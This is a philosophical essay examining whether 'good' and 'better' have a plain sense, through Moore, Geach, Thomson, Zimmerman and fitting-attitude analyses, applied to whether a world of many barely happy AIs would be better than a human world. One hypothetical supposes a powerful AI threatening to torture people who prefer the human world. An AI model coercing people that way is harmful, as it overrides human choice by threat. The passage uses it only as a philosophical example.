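Even if the English word "good" cannot express plain goodness, Richard Arneson, whom Almotahari and Hosein quote, thinks this should not trouble Moore. Einstein needed new concepts to state his theories, and a moral philosopher may need them too. We could stipulate that a new word, "good*", stands for the property Moore had in mind. Consequentialists could then say that we ought to produce as much good* as possible.

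Arneson rejects the second premise, that if we can think about plain goodness, we can use "good" to ascribe it. Almotahari and Hosein reply that his comparison with science supports them. Nobody had a name for the Higgs boson before particle physics, because nobody could come across one in daily life. But moral philosophers hold that ordinary people encounter plain goodness in pleasure, love and beauty, and rely on it in deciding what to do. It would be bizarre if people had noticed it for thousands of years without finding a word for it. Since they did find words for being good in some particular way, Arneson would have to explain why plain goodness was so much harder to name.

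A determined follower of Moore could say that only moral philosophers have seen the property clearly, and that everyone else is dimly aware of it at best. Pigden calls this position élitist but linguistically in order. He also objects on principle to philosophers who refuse to understand anything they can't translate into the existing language. People add new concepts to languages, so a thought can't be nonsense merely because nobody has had a word for it yet.

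The reply about the Higgs boson is persuasive against anyone who thinks both that plain goodness is familiar and that English cannot express it, but nobody has to hold both views. English has other expressions, such as "worth having for its own sake" or Cosker-Rowland's "desirable for its own sake". If these mean the same as "plainly good", people could have been using them to talk about plain goodness, whatever the limits of the word "good". Almotahari and Hosein ask why any other term should succeed where "good" and "goodness" fail. One answer is that "good", unlike "worth having for its own sake", has many other uses before nouns.

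A successionist could therefore restate the test sentence without "better", as the claim that World A is more worth bringing about for its own sake than World H. The grammar of phrases like "good knife" and "good tennis player" doesn't count against this claim. The claim may still be false, or perhaps nothing makes a world worth bringing about except what is good for its inhabitants, but linguistic evidence can't establish either.

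An invented word is less useful if it comes with a definition. Someone could stipulate that one world is "better*" than another if it contains more happiness, and then prove by arithmetic that World A is better*. Almotahari and Hosein accept that a theory on which we should maximise total pleasure needs no property of goodness. But someone who prefers World H can agree that World A contains more pleasure and ask why that should decide the matter.

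### Good as a possible world

The test sentence does contain a noun, since it calls World A a better *world*. Many consequentialists also speak of good worlds, outcomes or states of affairs rather than of plain goodness, and say that the right action is the one that brings about the highest-ranked world open to the agent. Almotahari and Hosein think that the noun doesn't help them. It would help only if "good" were attributive in "good possible world", so that the phrase meant good *as* a possible world, and if the resulting property were one that we could have a duty to promote. They argue that neither condition is met.

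Almotahari and Hosein begin with how nouns affect adjectives. If Imran Khan is famous and is a gardener, we can still deny that he is a famous gardener, because "famous gardener" can mean famous for gardening. But if the Prophet's sword is famous and is an object, we can't deny that it is a famous object, because "object" doesn't change the meaning of "famous". "Possibility" and "state of affairs" seem to behave like "object". If it is scary that God doesn't exist, and this is a possibility, then it is a scary possibility. Almotahari and Hosein infer that these very general nouns never make an adjective attributive, and so don't make "good" attributive.

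The word "never" is too strong. "There's a good possibility of rain" means that rain is likely, and "good" gets its meaning there from "possibility", much as it does from "knife" in "good knife". But this sense of "good" doesn't help a successionist. World A would be the better possibility in this sense if it were more probable, and many people who expect World A are dismayed by it.

Their other test is to spell out what the phrase means. We can say that someone is famous as a model or in her capacity as a model. It is much harder to understand "good as a possible world" or "good in its capacity as a possible world". They compare these phrases with "a good speed". Fifty-seven miles an hour may be a good speed for getting home on time or for avoiding a fine, but it isn't good simply as a speed. In the same way, World A may be good for some purpose the speaker has in mind without being good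 simply as a world.

Almotahari and Hosein also ask whether "good as a possible world" would rank anything if, contrary to their view, it had a meaning. Pete Sampras was more famous as a tennis player than the novelist David Foster Wallace was, but neither was more famous *as an object*. We can't say which objects are slightly famous as objects and which are very famous, because being an object gives us no basis for the comparison. Almotahari and Hosein think that being good as a possible world is similar, and that no world is better in this way than any other.

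This is convincing, as we can see by applying the phrase to Worlds A and H. Both are complete and possible, and neither is more complete or more of a world than the other. They differ in who lives there and how their lives go, and we cannot learn from the idea of a possible world whether one sort of life counts for more than another. "World" is therefore not what Thomson called a goodness-fixing kind, and Geach's footnote about a Creator making "a good world" does not supply the missing standard.

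Almotahari and Hosein add that even if such a standard existed, it is unclear why anyone should care about it. They ask why it should matter more whether a world is good merely as something that could have been real than whether it is good for its diversity of species, or good as an example of what humanity can achieve.

Peters's account of Geach requires only a noun, not a kind with a standard, but it still does not let us say that one world is better than another. Peters suggests that in "God is good", the noun "God" supplies the sense of "good", so the sentence means that God is good in the way proper to God. Believers who hold that God is unique may be content with a standard that applies only to God. If we treated "World A" likewise, World A would be good in the way proper to World A, and World H in the way proper to World H. Each standard would apply to only one world, so we could not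 use either to compare them.

So "better" in the test sentence does not mean better *as a world*. It may be short for something like "a better world to live in", which would raise the question of who is to live in it. Or it may mean, as Moore would have thought, that World A is a world and is plainly better. But Almotahari and Hosein have already argued that nothing can be plainly better. They say that their arguments apply to "better" as much as to "good", on the assumption that there is a relation of being a better world only if there is a property of being a good one.

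Almotahari and Hosein's case against the attributive reading can also be used against them. Many people think they understand "a better state of affairs". If the phrase does not mean "better as a state of affairs", and they insist they do not mean "better for somebody", the simplest explanation is that "better" has a plain use. Almotahari and Hosein admit that they have no complete account of what people mean in such cases. They suggest that the context may supply a qualification, that the speaker may only be recommending something, or that listeners may charitably find a meaning where there is none. Their example of misplaced charity is "More people have read books by Márquez than I have", which sounds fine in conversation but makes no sense on reflection.

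Nobody can say what would make the sentence about Márquez true, or what would count as evidence for it. The test sentence does not have this problem. Someone who says that World A would be better will usually reconsider on learning that its AIs feel nothing, or that they are all in agony, and a person who prefers World H will understand why. Almotahari and Hosein could reply that both people are thinking about what would be good or bad for the AIs. That may be so, but it is a claim about what the two people have in mind, which the grammar of "good" does not establish.

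## Whether "better than" makes sense without plain goodness

The test sentence says that World A would be better than World H, which could be true even if both were dreadful. Geach and Thomson argued mainly about "good", but Thomson, like Almotahari and Hosein, expected the same conclusion to hold for "better". However, even if nothing is plainly good, it does not follow that nothing is plainly better than anything else. Geach's own model adjective is "big", and every elephant is bigger than every flea even though nothing is just big.

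### Bigger without being big

Linguists call "big", "tall" and "heavy" gradable adjectives, because one thing can be bigger, taller or heavier than another. Byrne sets out a well-established account on which each adjective has a scale, such as height or weight, and each thing has a place on it. The noun picks out a comparison class, which fixes a threshold. A man might count as a tall man if he is at least six feet tall, but to judge whether he is a tall living thing we also have to consider giraffes and redwoods.

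Write s(x) for the size of x, measured by weight, and t(K) for the threshold that the noun K sets. Then:

- x is a big K if x is a K and s(x) > t(K).
- x is bigger than y if s(x) > s(y).

The noun does not appear in the second line. Suppose that a flea counts as big if it weighs more than 1 milligram, and an elephant if it weighs more than 5,000 kilograms. A 1.5-milligram flea is then a big flea, but a 2,000-kilogram elephant is not a big elephant. The elephant is still more than a billion times heavier than the flea, and we can calculate this without knowing what counts as big for either animal.

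The same account explains why a big flea need not be a big animal. A flea can pass the size threshold for fleas without passing the one for animals. Some arguments of this form look valid only because of facts about the world. If Bob is a big person and a child, he is surely a big child, because children are usually smaller than adults. The same inference fails if Bob is a giant, since a big person may be a small giant.

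Thomson's comparison of "good" with "big" therefore supports less than she wanted. She denied that there is any amount of goodness to maximise, but size does come in amounts. A child can try to make the biggest possible snowball without believing that anything is just big. If "good" worked exactly as "big" does, consequentialists could give up plain goodness and still tell us to bring about the best outcome, and successionists could keep the test sentence unchanged.

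Losing a finger is better than losing a hand, though neither is good. In the Tanner Lectures, Thomson treated "better" as simply the comparative of "good", and restated the question of what would make the world better as what would make it "more good". This suggests that a thing must be good to some extent before it can be better than something else. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, cites the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between two senses of "better". In the first, its opposite is "worse". In the second, it means "good to a higher degree", and its opposite is "less good". Losing a hand is worse than losing a finger, but it would be odd to call it less good. The test sentence needs only the first sense.

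### Goodness as a kind of betterness

In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, John Broome (1993) argues that we can restate anything we say with "good" by using "better than". For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. When we call an event good, we are usually comparing it with what would otherwise have happened. On this view, someone who knew which was better in every pair of alternatives would know everything about goodness.

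Not every property reduces to its comparative in this way. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river. But "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower, because width has an absolute zero. Broome thinks goodness has no such zero. Suppose one person assigns the values V(H) = 3 and V(A) = 5, and another assigns V(H) = −7 and V(A) = −5. Both say that World A is better by the same amount. Moore could still ask whether the two worlds are good or bad, but on Broome's view there is nothing more to ask until someone names another world to compare them with.

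Broome makes the same criticism of Thomas Nagel, who asked whether it is terrible to die at 82. It is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and Broome thinks this is almost all there is to say. If people asked whether the end of humanity would be terrible, he would presumably ask what they were comparing it with.

The lack of a zero also affects the argument about the hundred trillion barely happy AIs. Broome distinguishes a person's wellbeing from the goodness of her life. Wellbeing does have a natural zero, the level of a life with no pleasure, no pain and nothing else good or bad in it. An AI with a happiness of 0.1 is above that level, but that doesn't mean the world is better for containing it. Broome imagines someone who is unconscious all her life and asks whether it would have been better if she had never lived. Her wellbeing is zero, but to answer the question we still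 have to compare a world in which she lives with one in which she does not. So a successionist can't use the fact that each AI would be slightly happy to show that World A is better without first judging which worlds are better than which.

Rabenberg (2024) goes further in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, arguing that no outcome is good for anyone, although some outcomes are better for people than others. The argument relies on what Ruth Chang calls parity. Two outcomes are on a par for you if they are comparable, but neither is better for you and they are not equally good for you. Suppose neither a trip to the cinema nor a trip to the zoo is better for you. If they were equally good for you, slightly tastier popcorn would make the cinema trip better. It need not do so, which suggests that the trips are on a par.

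Now suppose that 100 hours of unconsciousness are on a par for you with 100 hours of intense pleasure mixed with intense pain. Replacing the last minute of unconsciousness with a minute of moderate pleasure, or of moderate pain, would probably leave the two on a par. Rabenberg also holds that anything on a par with an outcome that is good for you is itself good for you. The argument then runs:

1. If unconsciousness ending in a minute of pleasure is good for you, so is the mixture.
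2. If the mixture is good for you, so is unconsciousness ending in a minute of pain.
3. But unconsciousness ending in a minute of pain is not good for you.
4. So unconsciousness ending in a minute of pleasure is not good for you either.

Rabenberg argues that a sequence of this kind can begin with an outcome that is good for you if any outcome is. Many readers will reject the principle about parity rather than accept this. But even those who accept it can still say that the minute of pleasure is better for you than the minute of pain.

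Broome and Rabenberg make it plausible that betterness can do without goodness. They don't answer Thomson's question of what someone means by calling one thing better than another, but not better in any particular way. Broome gives as an example of ordinary betterness that sun is generally better than rain. Thomson could reply that sun is better for picnickers and worse for farmers in a drought. Broome also speaks of what is better "from some impersonal point of view", a notion Thomson found unintelligible. "Bigger" makes sense without bigness because there is such a thing as size, so the question is whether there is anything similar for "better" to compare.

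### One scale or many

A noun might affect "good" in either of two ways. On what we can call the threshold hypothesis, "good" has a single scale, as "big" has size, and the noun decides only how high on it a thing must come. On the scale hypothesis, the noun decides what we are measuring. Write g(x) for how good x is on a single scale, and g(x, K) for how good x is as a K:

- Threshold hypothesis: x is a good K if g(x) > t(K).
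- Scale hypothesis: x is a good K if g(x, K) > t(K).

If the threshold hypothesis is right, we can compare any two good things, because the noun drops out of the comparison, as it did with the flea and the elephant. Thomson's question whether St Francis was better than chocolate would then have an answer, even though it sounds silly. If the scale hypothesis is right, we can compare two things only if they are on the same scale. Asking whether a tennis player is better than a knife would make no more sense than asking whether a journey is longer than a box is heavy.

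Thomson's argument about the tennis player who plays chess can't decide between these hypotheses, because "good" would fail her test on either of them. A comparative version of it can:

1. Alfred is a better tennis player than Bertha.
2. Alfred and Bertha are both chess players.
3. So Alfred is a better chess player than Bertha.

The same argument works for fleas and "bigger". If one flea is a bigger flea than another, and both are animals, it is also a bigger animal, because neither flea changes size when we change the noun. But the argument about Alfred and Bertha fails. Suppose Alfred scores 8 for tennis and 2 for chess, while Bertha scores 5 and 6. Then he is the better tennis player and she is the better chess player. No single scale could give both results, since it would have to put Alfred both above and below Bertha. For nouns like these, the scale hypothesis is right, and "good"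 is less like "big" than Thomson suggested.

Other qualifications change only the threshold. If Tom is a good chess player for a child, we can still compare him with any adult, because "chess player" supplies the scale and "for a child" lowers the threshold.

"Good" can behave in both ways because it has many dimensions. *On Goodness* (2020) treats the word as gradable and multidimensional, and examines three explanations of how a particular use of it gets its dimension. Geach's is that a noun supplies it. Zoltán Szabó's is that "good" is an incomplete predicate, which the context has to complete. Muffy Siegel's is that "good" is a doublet, a pair of words that look the same but belong to different grammatical types. Byrne borrows an example from Szabó in which someone looking for something to prop up a television finds a thick volume and says, "This is a good book," meaning that it is good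 as a prop. The example suggests that we can't expect to find the scale just by looking at the noun, so an uninformative noun like "world" does not show that a speaker has no scale in mind.

Even the scale for "big" sometimes depends on the noun. Ann may be a bigger smoker than Bob but a smaller person, because we compare smokers by how many cigarettes they smoke. Nobody concludes from this that people have no size. Similarly, the failure of the argument about Alfred and Bertha shows that the noun often supplies the scale for "better", but not that it always does. A follower of Moore can say that "tennis player" supplies a scale, as "smoker" does, and that there is also a plain scale of value, as there is of size. But we can measure people's size by weighing them, and the follower of Moore has to explain what corresponds to weighing in the case of value.

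### A scale for worlds

The test sentence avoids the worst problem with comparing things like St Francis and chocolate, because World A and World H fall under the same noun. Comparing them is like comparing two tennis players, provided something supplies a scale. The meaning of "world" doesn't supply one, so it has to come from somewhere else.

If "better" needs to be completed as "good" does, "better in respect of happiness" is an obvious way to complete it. Thomson's view allows her to say that one world is happier than another, because "happier" already specifies what to compare. She titled one chapter of *Normativity* "Betterness Relations", and the plural suits her view that things are good in many different ways.

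There is more than one way to measure how happy a world is. If World A contains a hundred trillion barely happy AIs and World H contains ten billion much happier humans, World A has more happiness in total and World H has more on average. Which world is happier therefore depends on the measure. Once we choose one, we can calculate which world is happier, but the calculation does not establish which measure to choose or whether the happier world is better overall.

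Adding other dimensions makes the choice harder. Suppose that World A scores 9 for knowledge and 2 for love, while World H scores 4 and 6. If knowledge and love count equally, World A scores higher, by 11 to 10. If love counts double, World H scores higher, by 16 to 13. The same difficulty arises when we compare a tennis player who has a powerful serve with one who has more stamina, but there we can weight each quality by how much it helps a player win matches. Worlds have no such goal to set the weights. The weights would not matter if one world did better in every respect that anyone thought relevant, but successionists and their opponents rarely agree that one does.

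According to a review of his book *Rethinking the Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Larry Temkin finds it bizarre to doubt that one state of affairs can be simply better than another. He also often describes outcomes as good with respect to an ideal, such as well-being, which Thomson could accept as a way of being good. To conclude from this that one outcome is simply better than another, Temkin needs the ideals to combine into a single ranking, and being able to rank outcomes by each ideal separately does not guarantee that they do.

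The ranking might also have gaps. Worlds as different as A and H could be on a par, as the cinema and the zoo were. If so, adding one more happy AI to World A might improve it without making it better than World H. Moore's formula V(A) > V(H) can't represent this, because one of any two numbers is greater unless they are equal. If the worlds were on a par, the test sentence would be meaningful but false, and so would the claim that World H is better.

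### Ends as scales

Tennis players have a common scale because the aim of tennis is to win. End-relational accounts of goodness extend this idea to everything we call good. Stephen Finlay was the first to develop such an account in detail, and *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (Coffey, 2014) defends a different version. On Coffey's view, a thing is good if it is related in the right way to some end, or goal. "World A is good" may express a relation to an end even though it doesn't mention one. Similarly, "is in front of me" needs only one noun to make a sentence, but it expresses a relation between two things.

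On this kind of account, "better" can only be read relative to a purpose. "World A would be better" means that World A would serve some end better than World H would, and which end must be clear from context.

Coffey thinks Geach's argument fails to show that all goodness is relational, and starts instead from everyday judgements about things like newspapers, parking spaces and routes to work. Coffey argues that the best account of goodness in these cases makes it a relation to ends, and that "good" has the same meaning in moral judgements, so moral goodness must also be a relation to ends.

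An opponent could accept the account of parking spaces and the claim that "good" has one meaning, but say that good things have something other than ends in common. Cosker-Rowland, for example, proposes that they all give reasons to somebody. Coffey thinks any such alternative conflicts with too many of our ordinary judgements. But Coffey's own account also conflicts with some of them, because it implies that nothing is good for its own sake. Coffey regards this as the view's most troubling apparent weakness, and replies that goodness relative to ends can fill every role that philosophers have given to intrinsic goodness.

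A successionist might try to avoid choosing a further end by making World A itself the end. Finlay holds that a state of affairs can be good relative to itself, which Coffey denies. If Finlay is right, World A is good relative to the end of bringing about World A, but World H is equally good relative to the end of bringing about World H. Each side would then be right by its own standard, like the rival football supporters in Foot's example. They would contradict each other only if they shared an end. For example, two people who both want conscious beings to flourish can disagree about which world would serve that end better, and evidence about AIs could show that one of them is wrong.

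Geach and Thomson could accept all of these ways of completing "better world", because total happiness, a weighted list of ideals and a shared end each supply a scale without requiring "good" to have a plain use. So even if "good" is always attributive, the test sentence may still be meaningful, but anyone who uses it must be able to say what makes one world better than another. A successionist who can't do so has not yet made a definite claim, and neither has an opponent who says only that World H is better.

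But even if a successionist names a scale, someone can accept the resulting ranking and not care about it. To show that this person is wrong to prefer World H, the successionist needs a scale that ranks worlds by how much reason there is to prefer them, whatever anyone wants. Michael Zimmerman tries to provide one by explaining betterness in terms of which preferences are fitting.

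## Zimmerman's defence of intrinsic value

Thomson held that everything good is good in some way, and concluded that nothing is just plain good. Michael Zimmerman accepts her premise but denies that it undermines Moore's view. In *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001), which expands a defence he began in a 1999 article, he argues that intrinsic goodness, the goodness something has for its own sake, is itself one of the ways of being good.

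### A moral way of being good

Zimmerman thinks this way of being good is moral, in a wide sense of the word. In his entry on intrinsic value in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that if something is morally good in this sense, it follows only that morality requires us to favour it. A child's pleasure in a swim can therefore be morally good, although a pleasure can't be virtuous.

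Zimmerman can therefore answer Thomson's question "How do you mean?" with "intrinsically good", just as someone else might answer "good for England". He thinks Moore would have said the same, and that Thomson misdescribed Moore's view as being about things that are good in no particular way.

Against Geach, Zimmerman argues that the splitting test does not separate "good" from "yellow". Once we have said in what way a thing is good, he thinks, passing the test is "plain sailing". He gives three examples:

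1. "This is an apple that is good to eat" splits into "this is an apple" and "this is good to eat".
2. "This is a painting that is good to look at" splits into "this is a painting" and "this is good to look at".
3. "This is an intrinsically good state of mind" splits into "this is a state of mind" and "this is intrinsically good".

Colour words are also less simple than Geach supposed. Tucker, who credits Zimmerman with the point, notes that some things are only red for hair or red for a face, rather than simply red. Nobody concludes from this that nothing is simply red.

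If Zimmerman is right, "World A is an intrinsically better world than World H" likewise splits into two claims, that World A and World H are worlds and that World A is intrinsically better than World H. The word "world" supplies no standard, but that would not matter, because "intrinsically" would specify which kind of goodness the speaker had in mind.

### A reply on Geach's behalf

In *On Geach on Good*, Sven Danielsson (2007) thought that Zimmerman had not applied Geach's test at all. He points out that "an apple that is good to eat" already contains two statements, joined by "that", and Geach never denied that a conjunction splits into its parts. To apply the test, we need "good" in front of the noun, as in "this is a good apple to eat". This sentence would have to split into "this is good" and "this is an apple to eat", and it is doubtful that these together mean the same as the original.

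Danielsson is right about the apple and the painting. The state of mind is less clear, because "intrinsically good" comes before the noun in "an intrinsically good state of mind". Zimmerman takes this phrase to mean "a state of mind that is intrinsically good", which splits easily. Geach would have denied that it means this, or anything at all. The test can't settle who is right, since we have to know what the phrase means before we can tell whether it splits.

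Danielsson thinks Geach had a better reply, which was to find a noun for "good" to modify. Philosophers who believe in intrinsic value often explain it in terms of good ends or good ultimate ends. If "pleasure is intrinsically good" means that pleasure is a good ultimate end, "good" is attributive after all. Danielsson treats most of Thomson's examples the same way. Someone who is good at singing is a good singer, and apples that are good to eat are good things to eat.

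But Moore could accept this reply and keep most of what he wanted. An ultimate end is something people aim at for its own sake, so a good one is presumably worth aiming at for its own sake. A successionist could then say that World A would be a better ultimate end than World H, and a follower of Geach could no longer object to the grammar.

Danielsson denies that all these kinds of goodness belong on one scale, as fleas and elephants belong on a scale of size. He thinks that no single order of goodness contains both better lives and better worlds, and that no kind of goodness is the basic one. A Geachean asks separately whether this is a good life, a good character, a good society, or a good thing for these people, rather than what is simply better than what. Danielsson admits that this makes morality more complicated. It would also make the test sentence less important. World A might be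 the better ultimate end and still contain worse societies than World H, and we would have no further ranking to determine which mattered more.

### What Thomson attacked

Tucker defends Moore by distinguishing two properties that Thomson treated as one. Tucker calls one of them generic goodness. Thomson described it as the property that all good things share, that we ascribe when we say only "that's good", and that makes a thing good in any respect. Tucker agrees that there is no such property. Everything is good in some respect, as Thomson showed, and by similar reasoning everything is bad in some respect. Everything would then be both plainly good and plainly bad, which is absurd.

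The other property is intrinsic goodness, and Tucker argues that this was Moore's subject. In a second preface to *Principia Ethica*, Moore wrote that "good" commonly stands for several predicates and that he was concerned with only one of them. He said that whether a thing has this goodness depends only on its intrinsic nature. A useful thing is also good in some way, but its usefulness depends on what it brings about, so Moore would have contradicted himself if he had equated intrinsic goodness with generic goodness.

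In a footnote to *Normativity*, Thomson conceded that Moore seems to have had something like this in mind, but replied that there can be no intrinsic goodness unless there is generic goodness. Tucker suggests a reason someone might have for saying so. Moore explained that a thing is intrinsically good if it would be good even if it existed quite alone, and he did not say what the second "good" means. If it means generically good, though, everything passes the test, because even a heap of filth that existed alone would be a good example of a thing that exists alone. Tucker therefore restates the principle to say that if something is intrinsically good, it would still be *intrinsically* good if nothing else existed, which is not true of other kinds of goodness. This does not define intrinsic goodness, but Moore did not think anyone could.

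Tucker sides with Zimmerman but doubts that calling intrinsic goodness a way of being good will satisfy the critics. Some of them object to any goodness that is not relative to a person, a purpose or a kind. Being good in a moral way is not relative to any of these, so they would still object to intrinsic goodness. It cannot be goodness relative to the kind *state of affairs* either. Tucker agrees with Thomson that this kind sets no standard. He adds that states of affairs can also be good as means, so it is unclear why their intrinsic value should be the value they have *as* states of affairs.

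Tucker seems to be right that Zimmerman's intrinsic goodness is plain goodness in the usual sense, even though Zimmerman rejects the phrase "just plain good". Zimmerman has shown that a defender of Moore can accept Thomson's thesis that everything good is good in a way, but he still has to meet her demand to say what this way of being good is.

One response would be to refuse to define intrinsic goodness. Tucker compares it to the undefined terms that every theory needs. Someone who introduces such a term must explain how it connects with other terms, as Moore did. We should then judge the term by how well the whole theory works. Tucker also thinks we use the concept all the time, for example when we say that the suffering a natural disaster causes is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports some linguistic support from Poppy Mankowitz, who argued in 2024 that "good"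 has a moral sense that is not relative to any kind, standard or end. Almotahari and Hosein had inferred the opposite from their examples.

Tucker's (2017) wider study, *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, connects intrinsic value with reasons for action. Tucker thinks this connection may help Zimmerman show that intrinsic value is a kind of ethical goodness. But unlike Zimmerman, who thinks we can define intrinsic value, Tucker follows Moore in refusing to define it in terms of reasons or anything else.

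### Value and fitting attitudes

Perrine's *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value* summarises Zimmerman's account without its refinements. On this account, something has intrinsic value if and only if we are required to adopt a favourable attitude towards it when we consider it. Such attitudes include loving, respecting and caring about something. Zimmerman thinks that what has value in this sense is always fundamentally a state of affairs, such as someone's being pleased.

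The account descends from Moore's test of imagining a thing existing alone. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, first tried to define a thing's intrinsic value by asking what goodness the world would contain if it contained no goodness but that thing's. After critics faulted the details, he asked instead what attitude would be fitting for someone who contemplated the thing as such, ignoring its circumstances and consequences. For example, if we contemplate a man's enjoyment of a drink in this way, we ignore the headache it gives him the next day.

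Chisholm proposes a fitting-attitude analysis, on which to be good is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. Franz Brentano, C. D. Broad, Ross and A. C. Ewing held earlier versions of this view. One attraction is that "valuable" seems to mean fit to be valued, as "admirable" means fit to be admired. Howard's *Getting Attitudes Right* discusses a recent version by Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, who say that an attitude is fitting when it gets its object right, as belief does when its object is true and fear does when its object is fearsome.

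The attitude that corresponds to "better" is preference. For the test sentence, the analysis gives

World A is better than World H if and only if it is fitting to prefer World A to World H.

Zimmerman can now use Thomson's own example of "famous" to answer her. He can say that, just as being simply famous is being well known, being simply good is being something we ought to favour for its own sake. Thomson doubted that such a property deserved the name "good", but this doubt is not very serious, since "valuable" already means fit to be valued.

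The analysis also answers Foot's challenge to explain "a better state of affairs" without assuming consequentialism, because someone can be required to prefer an outcome without being required to bring it about. In her second rescue case, it may be fitting to prefer one death to five but still wrong to run someone over. Foot thought that a good person would not wish for the killing and its results taken together. Anyone who agrees can say that preferring them is not fitting, and people who disagree about the case still understand one another.

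Three objections apply to the whole family of analyses. First, Brand Blanshard objected that they reverse the order of explanation, because it is fitting to value pleasure only *because* pleasure is good. Ewing replied that what pleasure is like makes it both good and fitting to value. Ewing's reply is at least as natural as Blanshard's claim.

Another objection concerns bribes and threats. Howard describes a demon who will destroy you and your family unless you prefer one saucer of mud to another exactly like it. You have an excellent reason to prefer the first saucer, but it is no better. Similarly, if a powerful AI threatened to torture everyone who preferred World H, people would have a reason to prefer World A, but World A would be no better for it. McHugh and Way can say that such a preference is prudent but does not fit its object. This reply is right, but it works only if we can recognise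 fittingness without first asking which saucer is better. Critics who think we can't will suspect that the analysis is circular.

The third is that tying value to attitudes makes it relative to whoever has them. Dussault (2014), in *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value*, answers with the example of a beautiful sunset. The sunset is valuable because of features such as its colours, not because people respond to it. The response helps explain what it *is* for the sunset to be valuable. Cosker-Rowland uses a similar distinction against Foot's suspicion that plain goodness would have to be cut off from human interests and perspectives. Perhaps pleasure is plainly good because we would judge it good if we were ideally rational. It would still be plainly good, not merely good for those who made the judgement.

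Evaluating worlds is also difficult in practice because they are much too large for anyone to contemplate all at once. We have to consider their parts, and Perrine shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a whole is made up of three simple states of affairs, of which the first is worth 10 and the others nothing. The whole has six smaller parts, namely the three simple states and the three pairs of them. Each of the two pairs that include the first state is plausibly also worth 10. Adding up the values of all six parts therefore gives 30, although the whole contains only one thing worth having. To avoid this, Zimmerman distinguishes basic value from value that a state has only because of some other valuable state, so that we can count only basic value. An AI's happiness would count once, and not again as part of the happiness of its city. Moore would have added that the value of a whole may differ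 from the sum of the values of its parts.

### Judgements that seem to need plain goodness

Zimmerman's account explains what plain goodness would be, but does not show that we need it. Cosker-Rowland argues that we should accept plain goodness unless we have good reason not to, since many ordinary judgements seem to ascribe it. For example, we judge that it would be good if the United States apologised for slavery, and that it is good when volunteers keep a village post office open. Sceptics about plain goodness usually reply by paraphrasing such judgements, so each paraphrase is worth checking.

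The judgement that it is good that the Nazis lost the war is most obviously paraphrased as saying that their defeat was good for a great many people. A sceptic may add that it would be bizarre to say "it was good that they lost, but I don't mean that it was good for anyone". Cosker-Rowland replies that the remark sounds odd because it suggests that nobody benefited, or that the benefits were no part of what made the defeat good. Both suggestions are false, so the remark can sound bizarre even if the defeat was good simpliciter.

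Another problem for the paraphrase is that the defeat was bad for Nazi officials, who had enjoyed their power. If "good" meant "good for people on balance", their disappointment would have made the defeat slightly less good, yet hardly anyone thinks it did. The sceptic can instead say that a just and benevolent person would welcome the defeat, as Lenman proposed in the case of George and Joy. This paraphrase is much better, but it explains goodness by what it is right to welcome, and so comes close to a fitting-attitude analysis.

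When retributivists call a punishment good although it benefits nobody, a sceptic can take them to mean that it would be just. Foot and Thomson could both accept that as a claim about an act. But some people make a similar judgement where nobody acts. Suppose a murderer whom no court can reach loses his fortune in a flood. They may think this better than his dying rich and contented, although the flood was not an act of justice. They mean roughly that he got what he deserved, but they also think it is good that he got it. Many others regard his loss as only another misfortune. The disagreement suggests that the claim is meaningful, but doesn't show that it is true.

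Moore's comparison of a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone ever sees, seems to exclude "better for". The sceptic can say that the first world is more beautiful, or that it would be better to look at if anyone were there. Both claims are true, but Moore meant that the beautiful world is better even if no one sees it. Still, the comparison is weak evidence for plain goodness, because we compare the worlds by picturing them and may only prefer the view we have imagined.

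Unseen worlds are also a problem for fitting-attitude analyses. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, argues that on many accounts of favouring, there are good states of affairs that nobody could fittingly favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of happy egrets in a world with nobody to welcome their happiness. If welcoming something requires believing that it is so, anyone who welcomed this state of affairs would have a false belief, since there would then be somebody to welcome it. A defender can avoid the problem by choosing an attitude that does not require this belief, and preference seems suitable because we can prefer one imagined world to another without thinking that either is real. Humans can therefore prefer World A or World H now, even though no human could exist in World A to welcome it.

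A world of universal torment is a more difficult case for the sceptic than Moore's two worlds. In it, a billion beings are in constant agony, which none of them deserves and which benefits no one. If the alternative is a world in which the same beings are happy, the sceptic can say that the world of torment is worse for every one of them, and that seems to be a complete account of the difference. Nearly everyone would say that a world with no living things is also better than the world of torment, but the empty world has no inhabitants *for* whom it could be better.

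The sceptic may reply that the world of torment is bad for a billion beings and the empty world is bad for none. These facts surely explain why the empty world is better, but they do not themselves rank the two worlds, since someone could accept both facts and still ask which world to prefer. The same is true if we compare a world of a hundred beings in agony with a world of a billion different beings in agony. No one exists in both worlds, so neither world is worse for anyone than the other. The second is bad for more beings, and almost all of us also think that it is worse.

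Foot could supply the missing step by saying that a benevolent person would prefer the empty world, because benevolence aims at the good of others. This seems true, and it lets the sceptic keep the judgement. But it again makes "better" a matter of what someone rightly prefers. Zimmerman and Foot would then disagree mainly about whether the preference is explained by benevolence or by a requirement that applies even to people who are not benevolent. On either view, "the empty world is better" has a clear meaning, although the empty world is not better as a world, for a purpose or for anyone in it.

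### Fitting for whom?

The analysis makes World A better if it is fitting to prefer it, but leaves open whose preference has to be fitting. Howard explains why this matters with an example from McHugh and Way. Sarah and Steven are both in trouble, and it would be no better if Sarah escaped than if Steven did. Sam, who is Sarah's friend and doesn't know Steven, prefers that Sarah escape. Most people would find this preference fitting, and some would say that friendship requires it. If it is fitting, the analysis implies that it would be better if Sarah escaped. But Steven presumably has friends too, and their preferences would make it better if Steven escaped, which contradicts the first result.

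The same thing could happen with World A and World H. Suppose it is fitting for humans to prefer the world in which humanity continues, because it is theirs, and for AIs to prefer the world that belongs to AIs. Then each world would be better than the other.

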